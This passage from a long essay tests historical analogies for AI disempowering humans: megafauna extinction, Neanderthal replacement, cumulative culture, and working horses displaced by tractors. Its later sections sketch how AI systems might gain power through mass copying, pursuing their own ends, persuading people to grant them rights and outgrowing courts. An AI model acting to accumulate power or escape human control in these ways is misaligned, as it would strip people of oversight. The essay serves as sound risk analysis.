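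The main study supporting a climate explanation is Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*. They used 521 radiocarbon dates from the remains of large North American animals and 938 from human sites to estimate how both populations changed between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago. They found no relationship between human and animal numbers, but animal numbers fell when temperatures fell. The final declines roughly coincided with the start of a sudden cold period about 12,900 years ago.

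This is good evidence against a rapidly growing human population that wiped out animals as it spread, but weaker evidence against a slow decline from hunting. In the illustrative herd, the number of hunters could stay the same for 700 years while the animals disappeared, and a search for a correlation between the two would find none. Stewart and colleagues allow that a few hunters could have caused wide damage without any growth in the human population.

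The underlying data are also sparse. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had analysed the same dates with a different method and linked three cases of extinction to hunting and five to climate. Other critics of the 2021 study objected that nobody has accurate population measures for those years, and Stewart and colleagues (2022) responded in the same journal.

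The newest evidence for a climate explanation is the genome of a woolly rhinoceros, recovered from meat in the stomach of a wolf puppy found frozen in Siberia. The meat is 14,400 years old, a few centuries older than the estimated date of the species's extinction. Guðjónsdóttir, Lord and colleagues (2026), in *Genome Shows no Recent Inbreeding in Near-Extinction Woolly Rhinoceros Sample*, found none of the inbreeding expected in a population that had been shrinking for a long time. They conclude that the species collapsed quickly, most likely because the environment changed as the climate warmed. The genome is evidence that the collapse was fast, but the climate explanation rests on when it happened. A loss of 1% a year, whatever its cause, would remove 98% of a population in 400 years.

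If hunters killed off these animals, they should have left butchered bones, but archaeologists have found few sites where people clearly killed them. Re-examination has also weakened some of the evidence. *Australia's First Peoples* (2025) concludes that somebody probably cut a well-known giant kangaroo bone after it had dried out or fossilised, so the cut is not evidence of hunting. Those who think humans caused the extinctions reply that few bones survive from such a brief period, so the number of kill sites is about what one should expect.

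*The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review of 360 papers, found that 23% named humans as the main cause, 23% climate and 20% a mixture, while most of the rest named no main cause. Ecologists tended to favour humans, geologists who study the ice ages tended to favour climate, and most archaeology papers named no main cause. Almost all the studies of islands attributed the extinctions to people, though they disagree about how much was due to hunting and how much to fire, forest clearance or livestock. Svenning and colleagues are therefore more confident than their field when they rule out climate as a substantial cause, although a count of papers can't show who is right.

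Large animals died out at very different times in different places, and they had survived earlier ice ages. Climate alone does not easily explain these facts, so people probably contributed to the extinctions on most continents. The human role is clearest on islands, least clear in northern Eurasia, and still disputed in North America.

### Why Africa kept more of its large animals

Africa lost fewer of its large animals than Australia or the Americas, even though people have lived there longest. Researchers who blame humans for the extinctions usually explain this by pointing out that African animals evolved alongside humans, who began as poor hunters and improved over hundreds of thousands of years. Wary animals were more likely to survive and breed, so wariness could spread through a species during that time. Australian and American animals met skilled hunters suddenly and may not have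 recognised them as a threat. Alroy suggested that moose, elk and bison survived for a similar reason, because their populations in Europe and Asia had long experience of people. These species could also retreat north as the glaciers melted.

The hypothesis fits the intermediate losses in Eurasia, where animals had encountered earlier human species. But fossils can't show whether animals feared humans, and according to the 2025 review, researchers often invoke the naivety of prey without defining it or offering evidence.

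Africa may instead have lost its most vulnerable species earlier. Its sabre-toothed cats were gone by the time the main extinctions began, and the variety of its largest plant-eaters had been shrinking for over a million years. On this account, the surviving animals were those that could withstand people, and Africa's losses look small only because the count leaves out the earlier extinctions. Sandom and colleagues also mention the possibility that disease kept human numbers lower in Africa. Milder climate change is a less promising explanation, because South America's climate changed about as much as Africa's and its losses were among the worst in the world.

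The first two explanations can both be true. If wariness did protect African animals, then how fast humans gained their advantage mattered as well as how large it was, because a slow increase gave the animals time to adapt.

### How small an advantage could be enough

If hunting caused the extinctions, the hunters' advantage was modest by modern standards. They had spears, fire, cooperation and skills that each generation taught the next, but a mammoth could still kill any one of them. The illustrative herd survives if hunters kill 3% of it each year and dies out if they kill 4%. Like today's gorilla hunters, they meant to kill each animal but not to wipe out the species, and they had no surveys to show that they were doing so. One party can therefore disempower another by steadily applying a small advantage, without either being aware of where it leads.

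How much this case supports that conclusion depends on what killed the animals. If climate had already weakened them, hunters needed even less of an advantage, as Mithen's figure of 0.35% suggests, but human power also explains less of the result. If climate alone killed the large mammals of the continents, their extinction is not an example of human dominance. The island extinctions still would be, and the arithmetic would still show that such a decline is possible, though not that it happened to mammoths.

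People could also detect the decline by counting the illustrative herd every ten years. They would find it almost 10% smaller each time, and could halt the decline by killing a quarter fewer animals. The herd could neither measure the decline nor limit the hunting, so its survival would depend on every group of hunters agreeing to the limit and keeping to it.

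## Chimpanzees, Neanderthals and early humans: which abilities brought dominance

The hunters who may have wiped out the mammoths had an advantage that people usually call intelligence. The argument about gorillas works only if AI has the same advantage, so it matters whether that advantage was in fact intelligence.

### Clever animals that rule nothing

Chimpanzees never ruled mice and have arguably done worse than them, since mice live almost everywhere people do and chimpanzees live only in parts of Africa. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) points out in a list of objections that elephants don't rule moths either. The researcher Katja Grace writes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that elephants don't obviously control their environment more than gnats do. That may go too far, because elephants knock down trees and dig for water, but gnats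 aren't worse off when elephants do these things.

Chimpanzees and leopards are a better test of whether intelligence brings dominance than elephants and gnats, which barely compete and so have little reason to dominate each other. Chimpanzees and leopards share forests, and leopards kill chimpanzees. The blog post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* uses this case to argue that cleverer animals don't generally subdue or wipe out the less clever animals that threaten them. Its author claims no expertise and invites corrections, but this example is a real problem for the view that power rises steadily with intelligence.

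The post suggests that humans crossed a threshold of intelligence above which a species dominates every species below it. Extra intelligence below the threshold is just one useful trait among many, like speed or camouflage. This would explain why humans dominate chimpanzees but chimpanzees don't dominate leopards. It would also mean that the whole case for intelligence bringing dominance rests on one crossing by one lineage, from which we can't tell whether there is another threshold higher up.

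It is also not obvious which abilities made humans dominant. AI Impacts notes that a calculator does sums better than any person but has no power. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the philosopher Magnus Vinding reports that chimpanzees seem to beat people at some tests of working memory and some video games. The important differences, according to Vinding, are that people can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from each other, and cooperate unusually well within their own groups. All three help people use what others have already worked out.

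### Knowledge that outlives its inventors

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technology that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what one individual could invent. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the best-known case for its importance in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, partly by describing explorers who starved in places where local people lived well.

In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people who lived there gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo, but not to prepare it as the Yandruwandha did, and badly prepared nardoo destroys vitamin B1. Both men died. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived. Burke and Wills were capable and strongly motivated, but in a few weeks they did not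 work out the method that the Yandruwandha had learned from earlier generations.

Stories like this are suggestive, but they are hand-picked. Besides lacking knowledge, the explorers were exhausted before they began to live off the land and had no relatives or neighbours to help them. King survived because people fed him, so we can't use his case to separate the value of knowing a method from the value of having friends who know it.

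Henrich's other evidence comes from small, isolated populations that lost technology. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland stopped making kayaks and bows after an epidemic in the early 19th century, apparently because it killed the people who knew how. They started making them again when other Inuit arrived from Baffin Island in the 1860s. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia roughly 12,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland, and they had given up bone tools and stopped eating fish.

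In a 2004 paper on Tasmania, Henrich explained such losses with a simple model. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but learners vary, and occasionally one does better than the teacher. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

Δz = β(ln N + 0.577) − α

where *N* is the number of learners, *α* is how far a typical learner falls short, and *β* is how widely learners vary. More learners mean more chances that somebody improves on the original. If *α*/*β* is 7, the skill survives in a population of more than about 600. If it is 9, the skill needs about 4,500 people. A population that shrinks or loses contact with its neighbours would therefore lose its hardest skills first, even though its members are as clever as before.

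Critics, including the philosopher Krist Vaesen, object that the model assumes learners can find and copy the most skilled person in the whole population. If children mostly learn from their parents, population size matters much less. Population size also doesn't reliably predict how complex people's tools are across recorded hunter-gatherer societies, and in some comparisons the risk of going hungry seems to predict it better. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals and other game gave them a better return for their effort. The Tasmanian case is therefore weak evidence that isolation makes people lose skills, though the broader claim that people rely on inherited knowledge doesn't depend on this case.

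Grace illustrates that claim by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American of today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, but Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture and electronics. Intelligence produced much of what Bob has, but it was mostly other people's intelligence. Bob also has banks, instant messages and millions of people to trade with, while Alice might attend an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace observes that even today, geniuses live much like everybody else. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, an advantage far short of dominance.

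The timing of human power also fits this account. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. So for about 94% of that time, people with brains much like ours had no farms, cities or books. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes the writer David Chapman, who concludes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years.

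Chapman's conclusion seems too strong. Another commenter replies that early *Homo sapiens* already depended on cooking, grinding and other ways of preparing food that children had to learn. People also reached Australia long before anyone farmed, and if they caused large mammals there to go extinct, they already had a power that no chimpanzee has had. Still, human power grew enormously over the past 10,000 years while human brains changed little, so better brains can't explain most of that growth.

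Individual intelligence still matters, because an animal must be able to absorb a culture before it can gain power from it. People have raised chimpanzees in their homes, surrounded by human language and tools, but the chimpanzees didn't learn to hold a conversation or farm. The premise that human capabilities brought human power holds if "capabilities" includes the inherited knowledge and cooperation of whole societies, but not if it means only individual intelligence.

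### Neanderthals as near equals

Chimpanzees differ from people in too many ways to show which difference brought human dominance, so Neanderthals are a closer comparison. Their lineage split from that of modern humans roughly 520,000 to 630,000 years ago, according to *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026). Neanderthals lived from Spain to Siberia, made tools, hunted large animals and had brains slightly larger than ours. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago.

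By then, Neanderthals had shared northwestern Europe with modern humans for up to 7,000 years, according to *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026), which dates modern humans there from about 47,000 years ago. *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old* (2021) gives a shorter overlap in Europe of 3,000 to 5,000 years. The two populations had already met and interbred between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, probably in the Middle East.

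People whose ancestry lies outside Africa inherited about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, with individuals ranging from 1% to 4%. Different people carry different pieces, so about 40% of the Neanderthal genome survives in living people, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Frequently asked questions* (2018). Whether this counts as a kind of survival is partly a matter of judgement, but for 40,000 years there have been no Neanderthal communities to make decisions about their own future.

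Early modern humans in Europe weren't secure either. If they had a decisive advantage over Neanderthals, it didn't save the groups at Zlatý kůň, in what is now Czechia, and Ranis, in Germany. The skull in the 2021 study belonged to a woman from Zlatý kůň, whose people left no detectable descendants among later Europeans or Asians. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (2024) found that she was distantly related to the people at Ranis and that their whole population numbered only in the hundreds.

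Nobody knows what modern humans intended towards Neanderthals, since intentions can't be inferred from bones and stone tools. Modern humans lived in scattered bands, which could hardly have planned to remove a population spread across a continent. The two groups may sometimes have fought over land, and they certainly sometimes had children together.

### Replacement without any advantage

Most explanations of the Neanderthals' disappearance rest on the assumption that modern humans were better at something. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, tested whether that assumption is necessary. In their model, Europe has room for a fixed number of bands, all Neanderthal at first. At each step, one randomly chosen band dies out and a copy of another randomly chosen band takes over its territory, so bands of both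 species are equally likely to die out and equally likely to spread. The only difference between the species is that a band of modern humans occasionally arrives from Africa, while no Neanderthals migrate there.

Under these rules modern humans always outlast the Neanderthals. The number of Neanderthal bands drifts up and down at random until it reaches zero, and then it can't recover because no Neanderthals are left anywhere else. If the modern human bands in Europe die out, more arrive later.

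A rough calculation shows how the small chances add up. Suppose Europe holds 500 bands and a newly established band is no better than the others. The chance that its descendants eventually take over all 500 territories is then 1 in 500. If newcomers establish themselves 1,500 times, and each line either dies out or takes over before the next arrives, the chance that one of them takes over is 1 − (1 − 1/500)¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%, even though each newcomer would probably fail.

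Kolodny and Feldman also modelled Neanderthal migration to Africa, although archaeologists have found no sign of it. The larger population's advantage was then more than proportional to its size, because it sent out more migrants and each migrant had a smaller population to take over. With ten times as many bands in Africa as in Europe, the odds favoured modern humans by somewhat less than 100 to 1.

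The obvious objection is that replacement by chance would be slow. Kolodny and Feldman compared the model with an overlap of 12,000 years. They found that if Europe held 5,000 people in bands of 50, that period would be long enough as long as a typical territory changed hands at least once every 500 years or so, which is about 24 times in total. If the overlap lasted only 5,000 years, as some of the newer dates suggest, the same 24 changes would require one roughly every 210 years. Hunter-gatherer bands may well have died out or moved that often, but the model becomes less plausible the shorter the overlap was.

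The archaeological record also seems to show modern humans spreading steadily, not drifting up and down. Kolodny and Feldman reply that when random drift ends in replacement, the spread often looks steady, especially near the end. Their model would gain support from signs that modern humans became common in Europe and then grew scarce again, which would be very unlikely if they had a strong advantage. The population of Zlatý kůň and Ranis partly fits that pattern because it vanished, but it numbered only a few hundred people and was never common.

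The burst of new tools and art in Europe around the time of the replacement and afterwards is further evidence against pure chance. Population densities there rose two- to tenfold in many places. These changes seem to reflect better minds or a richer culture. Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) describes an earlier mathematical model in which a higher level of culture could have been enough for modern humans to prevail. Kolodny and Feldman suggest, however, that the burst may have been a result of the encounter and not its cause. Before the replacement, the two species' tools in the Middle East were indistinguishable, and the full range of new tools and art reached Siberia, East Asia and Australia only 10,000 to 20,000 years later.

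Kolodny and Feldman acknowledge that two of the model's assumptions are false. The species interbred, and they very likely differed in ways that affected survival. The second false assumption matters less than it seems to, because luck overwhelms a small advantage in a small population. When only hundreds or thousands of individuals were competing, an advantage of 0.1%, or perhaps even 1%, might have made little difference.

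The model shows that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without being cleverer, but it doesn't rule out that they were cleverer. It also doesn't explain why the migrants all came from one side or why Africa held more people. If better hunting or stronger alliances had made the African population larger, ability would still have decided the outcome, but earlier and in Africa.

### Minds, numbers and connections

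Newer work makes a large difference in intelligence between Neanderthals and early modern humans look unlikely. In *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the brains of these two populations with gaps between groups of people today. They estimated the sizes of 13 brain regions from scans of Americans and Chinese people. In nine of them, the two groups differed more than published estimates suggest Neanderthals differed from the modern humans of their time. The Neanderthal differences predict a gap in cognitive ability of at most 0.14 standard deviations. If abilities in both populations followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen modern human would outscore a randomly chosen Neanderthal at most about 54% of the time.

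These estimates come from the inside of skulls, which preserve a brain's shape but not its wiring, and the size of a brain region is a poor guide to ability. Naomichi Ogihara, who co-wrote an earlier study that found a smaller cerebellum in Neanderthals, said in Scientific American's *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* that even a small average difference could matter over many generations. That is true in a large population, but whether it was true of Neanderthals depends on how many people were competing with each other, which is not well known.

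Genetic decline has also become a less likely explanation. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues recovered DNA from 27 late Neanderthals in Belgium and France and found that harmful mutations had not built up over time. The best-preserved genome showed no sign of recent inbreeding. However, *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026) reports more diversity in maternally inherited DNA at one French site older than 57,000 years than anyone has found at a single later site. Neanderthals could have lost some old lineages without becoming unhealthy.

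Neanderthals may have merged with modern humans rather than died out. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, calculate that small, repeated arrivals of modern humans could have replaced nearly all Neanderthal DNA within 10,000 to 30,000 years, even if modern humans had no advantage. But if modern humans were steadily joining Neanderthal groups, late Neanderthals should carry long stretches of modern human DNA, and none of the 16 Neanderthals from the past 50,000 years with usable nuclear DNA has any. Yet all 13 modern humans with sequenced genomes who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago had Neanderthal ancestors, possibly because the children of mixed couples mostly grew up among modern humans. Dilution may have happened elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why Neanderthals disappeared from Belgium and France.

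Population size and social ties look like more promising explanations for why modern humans outlasted Neanderthals. Researchers at the universities of Montreal and Cambridge modelled both populations during the climate shifts of the period and concluded that modern humans may have survived because their groups were better connected (ScienceAlert, 2026). Henrich's model helps explain why connections would matter, since connected groups can relearn what one of them forgets and shelter each other's survivors. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) reports that, in simulations of Ice Age Europe, climate rarely wiped out the Neanderthals unless the incoming modern human population grew large.

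These are all models of a poorly recorded event, the replacement of the Neanderthals, and several quite different ones reproduce it. They still weaken the common assumption that AI would endanger people only if it were as far above them as they are above chimpanzees, because Neanderthals were probably about as clever as the people who replaced them.

### What AI systems could inherit

If shared knowledge made humans powerful, AI systems start in a much better position than Alice did. Developers train language models on a large part of what people have ever written, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Grace's best guess in 2022 was that AI systems would easily outdo people at extracting information from humanity's shared stock and at coordinating with each other. If that is right, attributing human dominance to cumulative culture instead of individual intelligence makes AI look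 more dangerous.

AI systems can also avoid some of the losses in Henrich's model. A human expert takes 20 or 30 years to train and eventually dies, and an apprentice usually learns a worse version of the skill. Software can be copied exactly in minutes. In Henrich's equation, *α* is therefore close to zero for anything an AI system has already learned, so preserving a skill doesn't require thousands of learners. Copying could also matter in the way that population size may have mattered more than intelligence in the Neanderthal case. An AI population can double whenever somebody supplies enough computers, which gives it a source of newcomers that its competitors can't match.

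This partly answers another of Grace's objections. She argues that people who expect one superhuman machine to invent unbeatable weapons are confusing what a person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it, and adding a machine somewhat cleverer than him wouldn't have made it quick. But 100,000 copies of that machine working together would be more like a society than a person, and Grace accepts that AI systems on that scale could achieve what societies achieve. Whether AI systems could disempower humans then depends on how much work they do in total and how much of it serves their own ends, not on how clever any one of them is.

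But if this account of human power is right, people have some protection against AI systems. Bob can order drinks from abroad because he has money, a legal identity and a bank that deals with him. An equally clever person with none of these would be nearly helpless in the same city. Grace points out that AI systems may know everything Bob knows and still lack these things, because people may decide not to let them own property, sign contracts or hold office. The money an AI system earns normally goes to its owner, so the system could make society richer for years without becoming more powerful itself.

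Neanderthals could not have done anything similar. They had no institutions that modern humans needed to join, and a newcomer could take over an empty valley without permission. People today, by contrast, own the computers that AI systems run on, and for now those systems can act in the world only through accounts, machines and workers that people control. This protection lasts only as long as people are willing to maintain it. Grace herself imagines AI systems persuading people to grant them rights, and a company that profits from giving its systems more access has a reason to do so without any persuasion.

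Some knowledge also isn't written down. People learn habits by living with others, and a factory embodies its designers' work in a form even its owner may be unable to explain. Grace thinks AI systems could acquire this knowledge too if people gave them the same opportunities, so their access to it would again depend on people.

### A second threshold or a difference of degree

Vinding accepts that culture made humans powerful and concludes that AI can't make the same gain, because humans have already gone from having no symbolic language or accumulating technology to having both. A later mind can know more physics than people do, but it can't be the first to know any. On this view, chimpanzees can't understand human politics at all, but people can already use their knowledge of physics, computation and economics to say a good deal about any future intelligence.

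Vinding supports this with chess ratings, in which the difference between two players predicts how often each will win. A beginner is rated about 300 and the best human ever 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would be rated about 3,600. The gap between a beginner and the best human is more than three times the gap between the best human and perfect play. Computers also took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion. If other abilities are like chess, the human range is wide, and the best people are fairly close to the highest level possible.

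The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. Vinding estimates that a champion would score about 1.5% against a perfect player. The champion would understand the rules completely and could probably follow an explanation of each move afterwards, but would still lose almost every game. The outcome of a contest depends on the gap between the two sides, even if that gap is small compared with how far both have come from zero. The ability to understand a stronger party is an advantage that gorillas lack, but it doesn't guarantee the ability to stop that party.

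Speed could also make a difference of degree feel like a difference of kind. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* imagines being awake for only one day each month while everyone else lives normally. The sleeper is as clever as anyone and could learn about any one thing they had missed, but would soon fall too far behind to catch up. People might be in the same position in a world full of AI systems that think 30 times faster than they do.

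So even if Vinding is right that no second threshold exists, humans could still lose control. The large mammals may have died out because hunters used a small advantage over them for centuries, and Neanderthals may have disappeared without facing any advantage in ability. A second threshold would leave people with less warning and less ability to act on it, because they could not follow what was happening or borrow the stronger party's tools, as they can when the difference is only one of degree.

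Seeing whether people can still learn what AI systems discover would be more informative than test scores for judging whether AI will differ from humans in degree or cross a second threshold. Tests of *Homo sapiens* 100,000 years ago would have given a psychologist little reason to predict cities, and comparing human and Neanderthal brains gives no hint that one species was about to replace the other. Chimpanzees can't learn physics, however patiently they are taught. If human experts can learn an AI system's discoveries once somebody explains them, the difference is one of degree, even if no person would have made those discoveries. If experts repeatedly fail to learn them despite good explanations and plenty of time, that would be evidence of a second threshold.

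One could also measure how much people add to the work of AI systems. Grace notes that the fair comparison is between AI systems acting alone and humans who have the latest AI tools, rather than unaided humans. She suspects that the two may perform about equally well on large, important decisions, where the time it takes to consult a tool hardly matters. If that remains true as the systems improve, human ability is rising along with them. But if adding a skilled person to a team of AI systems stops helping with most kinds of important work, people will no longer be helping to build the knowledge that others use, which is one of the things that set them apart from chimpanzees.

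Finally, researchers could cut a group of AI systems off from new human work and track whether their knowledge keeps growing. If errors piled up and progress stopped, the systems would still depend on human culture, and people could limit the systems' power by limiting their access to it. If the systems kept improving on each other's results for many rounds, they would have their own cumulative culture, which is what made people powerful, and would no longer need people for it. That alone wouldn't prove that people had fallen below a threshold, since people might still be able to read the results and learn from them.

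## Working horses: losing value when a substitute arrives

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). By 1960 the whole country had about three million, because the animals were no longer worth what they cost to keep. Nobody was hostile to horses, and many farmers were fond of theirs. People could end up in the same position if AI systems improve so much that adding a skilled person to the team no longer helps.

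### How the horses disappeared

Cars and lorries replaced horses in the cities first. The number of horses kept outside farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. Some armies kept using horses for longer. German forces used more than a million in the Second World War, though American troops used few, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*.

The change took about 40 years on farms. The animal counts below come from Csorba (1959), *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a US Department of Agriculture report. The early tractor figures come from *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South* in Small Farmer's Journal and from census totals quoted by Harold William Thorpe.

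| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors on farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 3.6% of farms had one |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 900,000 |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | one for every four farms |
| 1956 | 3.9 million | about one for every farm |

The 1954 census was the first to find more tractors than horses and mules, as Southeast AgNet (2026) reports.

Earlier machines had made more work for horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out in *Labor in the Second Machine Age* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, while railways replaced stagecoaches. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* (2025) describes the same pattern in England. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, but only one was still running three years after the railway opened. Passengers and goods still had to get to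 and from the stations, though, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The petrol engine was different because it eventually did almost everything a horse could do. The first tractors were huge and could plough a field but not weed between rows of growing crops. A tractor that could do both went on sale in 1924, and rubber tyres made tractors useful for haulage too in the 1930s. In 1915 a tractor maker had assured farmers in a sales booklet that they would always need some horses for light jobs. That forecast still looked sound in 1940, when most farms had horses or mules and no tractor. Decades of working alongside a machine are therefore weak evidence about whether it will eventually take over.

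Farmers didn't have to kill many horses to reduce their numbers, because they controlled breeding and could let old animals die without replacing them. In 1940 the farm population fell by 314,000, while inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000 for animal food. Slaughter later became more common, and in 1956 it equalled almost half of that year's fall. Olmstead and Rhode report that many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, partly out of attachment. That attachment rarely led farmers to breed new ones.

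Humans had always controlled working horses, so the horses had no control over their future to lose. People fed and sheltered them and kept them in large numbers because they were useful, but the horses had no say in how long this would last.

### Why comparative advantage didn't save them

Economists who doubt that machines could make people unemployable often appeal to comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other work to do it than someone else would. Even a worker who is worse at every task has a comparative advantage in something.

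*Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example of comparative advantage. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough should therefore give one to the horse. The tractor then ploughs the other two and has time to haul 30 ton-miles, compared with 20 if it ploughed all three. The horse adds 10 ton-miles a day, although the tractor is better at both jobs.

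Now suppose haulage sells for 10 cents a ton-mile. The horse frees the tractor to haul an extra 10 ton-miles a day, which adds $1, and its feed, stable and care cost 80 cents a day, so the farmer keeps it. As tractors spread, the price of haulage falls to 6 cents. The horse has the same comparative advantage as before, but the extra 10 ton-miles are now worth only 60 cents, so the farmer loses 20 cents a day by keeping it.

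Under the theory of comparative advantage, two existing parties can both gain by specialising and trading, but the weaker one may still not earn enough to live on. People whose wages fell too low could still grow food and trade with each other, as they did before the machines came, but only if they kept enough land and tools. Horses owned no land. American farmers used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915 and 5 million in 1960, and most of the difference went to growing things for people.

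The usual explanation for why working horses lost their value, that they cost more to feed than they earned, is too narrow. Feed became cheaper as tractors spread, which should have helped the horses. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but the other costs of keeping a horse fell less. Horses also took time to look after, and an idle horse needs care that an idle tractor doesn't. American farmers spent 792 million hours caring for horses and mules in 1944, or roughly 63 hours per animal.

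AI could likewise make food and housing cheaper, and people could then live on lower wages. Whether that would be enough depends partly on how fast wages fell. In a discussion below the same essay, its author sketches a model in which investors choose between equipment for workers and machines that need no workers. Wages then grow at the rate

(*h* − (1 − *α*)*r*) ÷ *α*

where *h* is the yearly improvement in technology that helps workers, *r* is the yearly improvement in technology that replaces them, and *α* is labour's share of the income from work that still uses people, usually taken as two thirds. If *r* is 10%, *h* has to be at least 3.3% to stop wages falling. If *h* is only 2%, wages fall by 2% a year and halve in about 35 years. The model assumes that buyers don't care whether a person or a machine did the work, which is false of some work, but it shows that technology can keep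 making workers more productive while their wages fall.

### Leontief's comparison and the replies

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief made the best-known comparison between workers and horses. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that people would become less important in production, just as horses had in farming. He also argued, in a passage that Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces, that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions.

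He also warned that productivity figures can hide such a change. If tractors replace eight of ten horses and the harvest stays the same, the harvest per horse is five times larger, even though horses are now worth less. Output per worker could likewise rise while employers were learning to do without workers.

Leontief's forecast has a poor reputation. He wrote in 1982 that American unemployment was rising from one business cycle to the next, and that trend ended almost immediately. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) finds his essay right on some points and wrong on others. The tractor also seems to be evidence against him, since it replaced people as well as horses, and most people who left farming found other work, while the horses did not. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor was saving the labour of about 1.7 million farm workers a year. Steckel and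 White report that the number of people working on American farms has fallen from 13 million in 1910 to about 6 million, while the country's population has more than tripled.

Acemoglu and Restrepo explain the difference between workers and horses in *The Race Between Man and Machine*. People have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks, such as repairing the machines that took over the old ones, and horses had no such advantage. This explanation fits the past well, but the advantage protects workers only while they learn new tasks better or more cheaply than machines do. An AI system that could learn a new job as soon as somebody invented it would remove that advantage.

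Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people are deeply social and want to deal with other people. Some jobs would survive for that reason, much as racing and riding survived for horses. Such demand can be substantial. The United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, more than in 1960, but racing and riding supported far fewer animals than farm work once had.

Leontief himself pointed out the most important difference in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), where he wrote that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. He wanted governments to shorten the working week and top up family incomes through taxes and benefits. The average week in American manufacturing had already fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s while pay rose, though it hardly changed over the next three decades.

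Unlike horses, people can also buy what the economy produces and own property, including shares in the companies whose machines replace them. But being customers doesn't protect people by itself, because those without wages can buy things only if they have property or somebody gives them money. The economic argument therefore depends on whether people would keep their property and political power once nobody needed their work.

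### Ants, bees and bargains between unequals

People who expect advanced AI to have no use for humans sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) replies in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that this isn't because ants have nothing to offer. They could clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, find leaks, chase away pests, or leave a kitchen when asked. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, so Grace guesses that a colony would work for $5 a day. The speed at which meat ants strip a carcass suggests that the colony could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor for that money, while human cleaners cost about $35 an hour.

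The deal fails because people can't tell ants what they want or what they would give in return. An ant may also be unable to remember a promise it made five minutes ago. Humans and AI systems can talk to each other, so a failure to communicate won't stop them from trading. Grace adds that the two sides wouldn't need to share all their ideas, since even "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a useful offer to an ant.

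This answers the comparison with ants well, but horses are a harder case. People could communicate with horses well enough to work with them every day for thousands of years, and still stopped using them when something cheaper came along. Grace concedes that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything people can. She adds that this needn't happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and that people might keep various niche uses for a while if their situation resembled that of ants.

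Trust may also be harder to establish than communication. Two companies can rely on a contract because a court will enforce it against either of them. If AI systems became more powerful than the courts, people would have to rely on the systems' own reasons for keeping an agreement.

Very unequal species sometimes benefit each other. People feed and house gut bacteria, which help them digest food. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander close to their young. The wolves don't attack, apparently because the monkeys' presence makes rodents easier to catch. People could wipe out bees but have good reason to look after them, because bees pollinate crops. An optimist can add that greater capability makes both cooperation and killing easier, so more powerful AI needn't be more dangerous.

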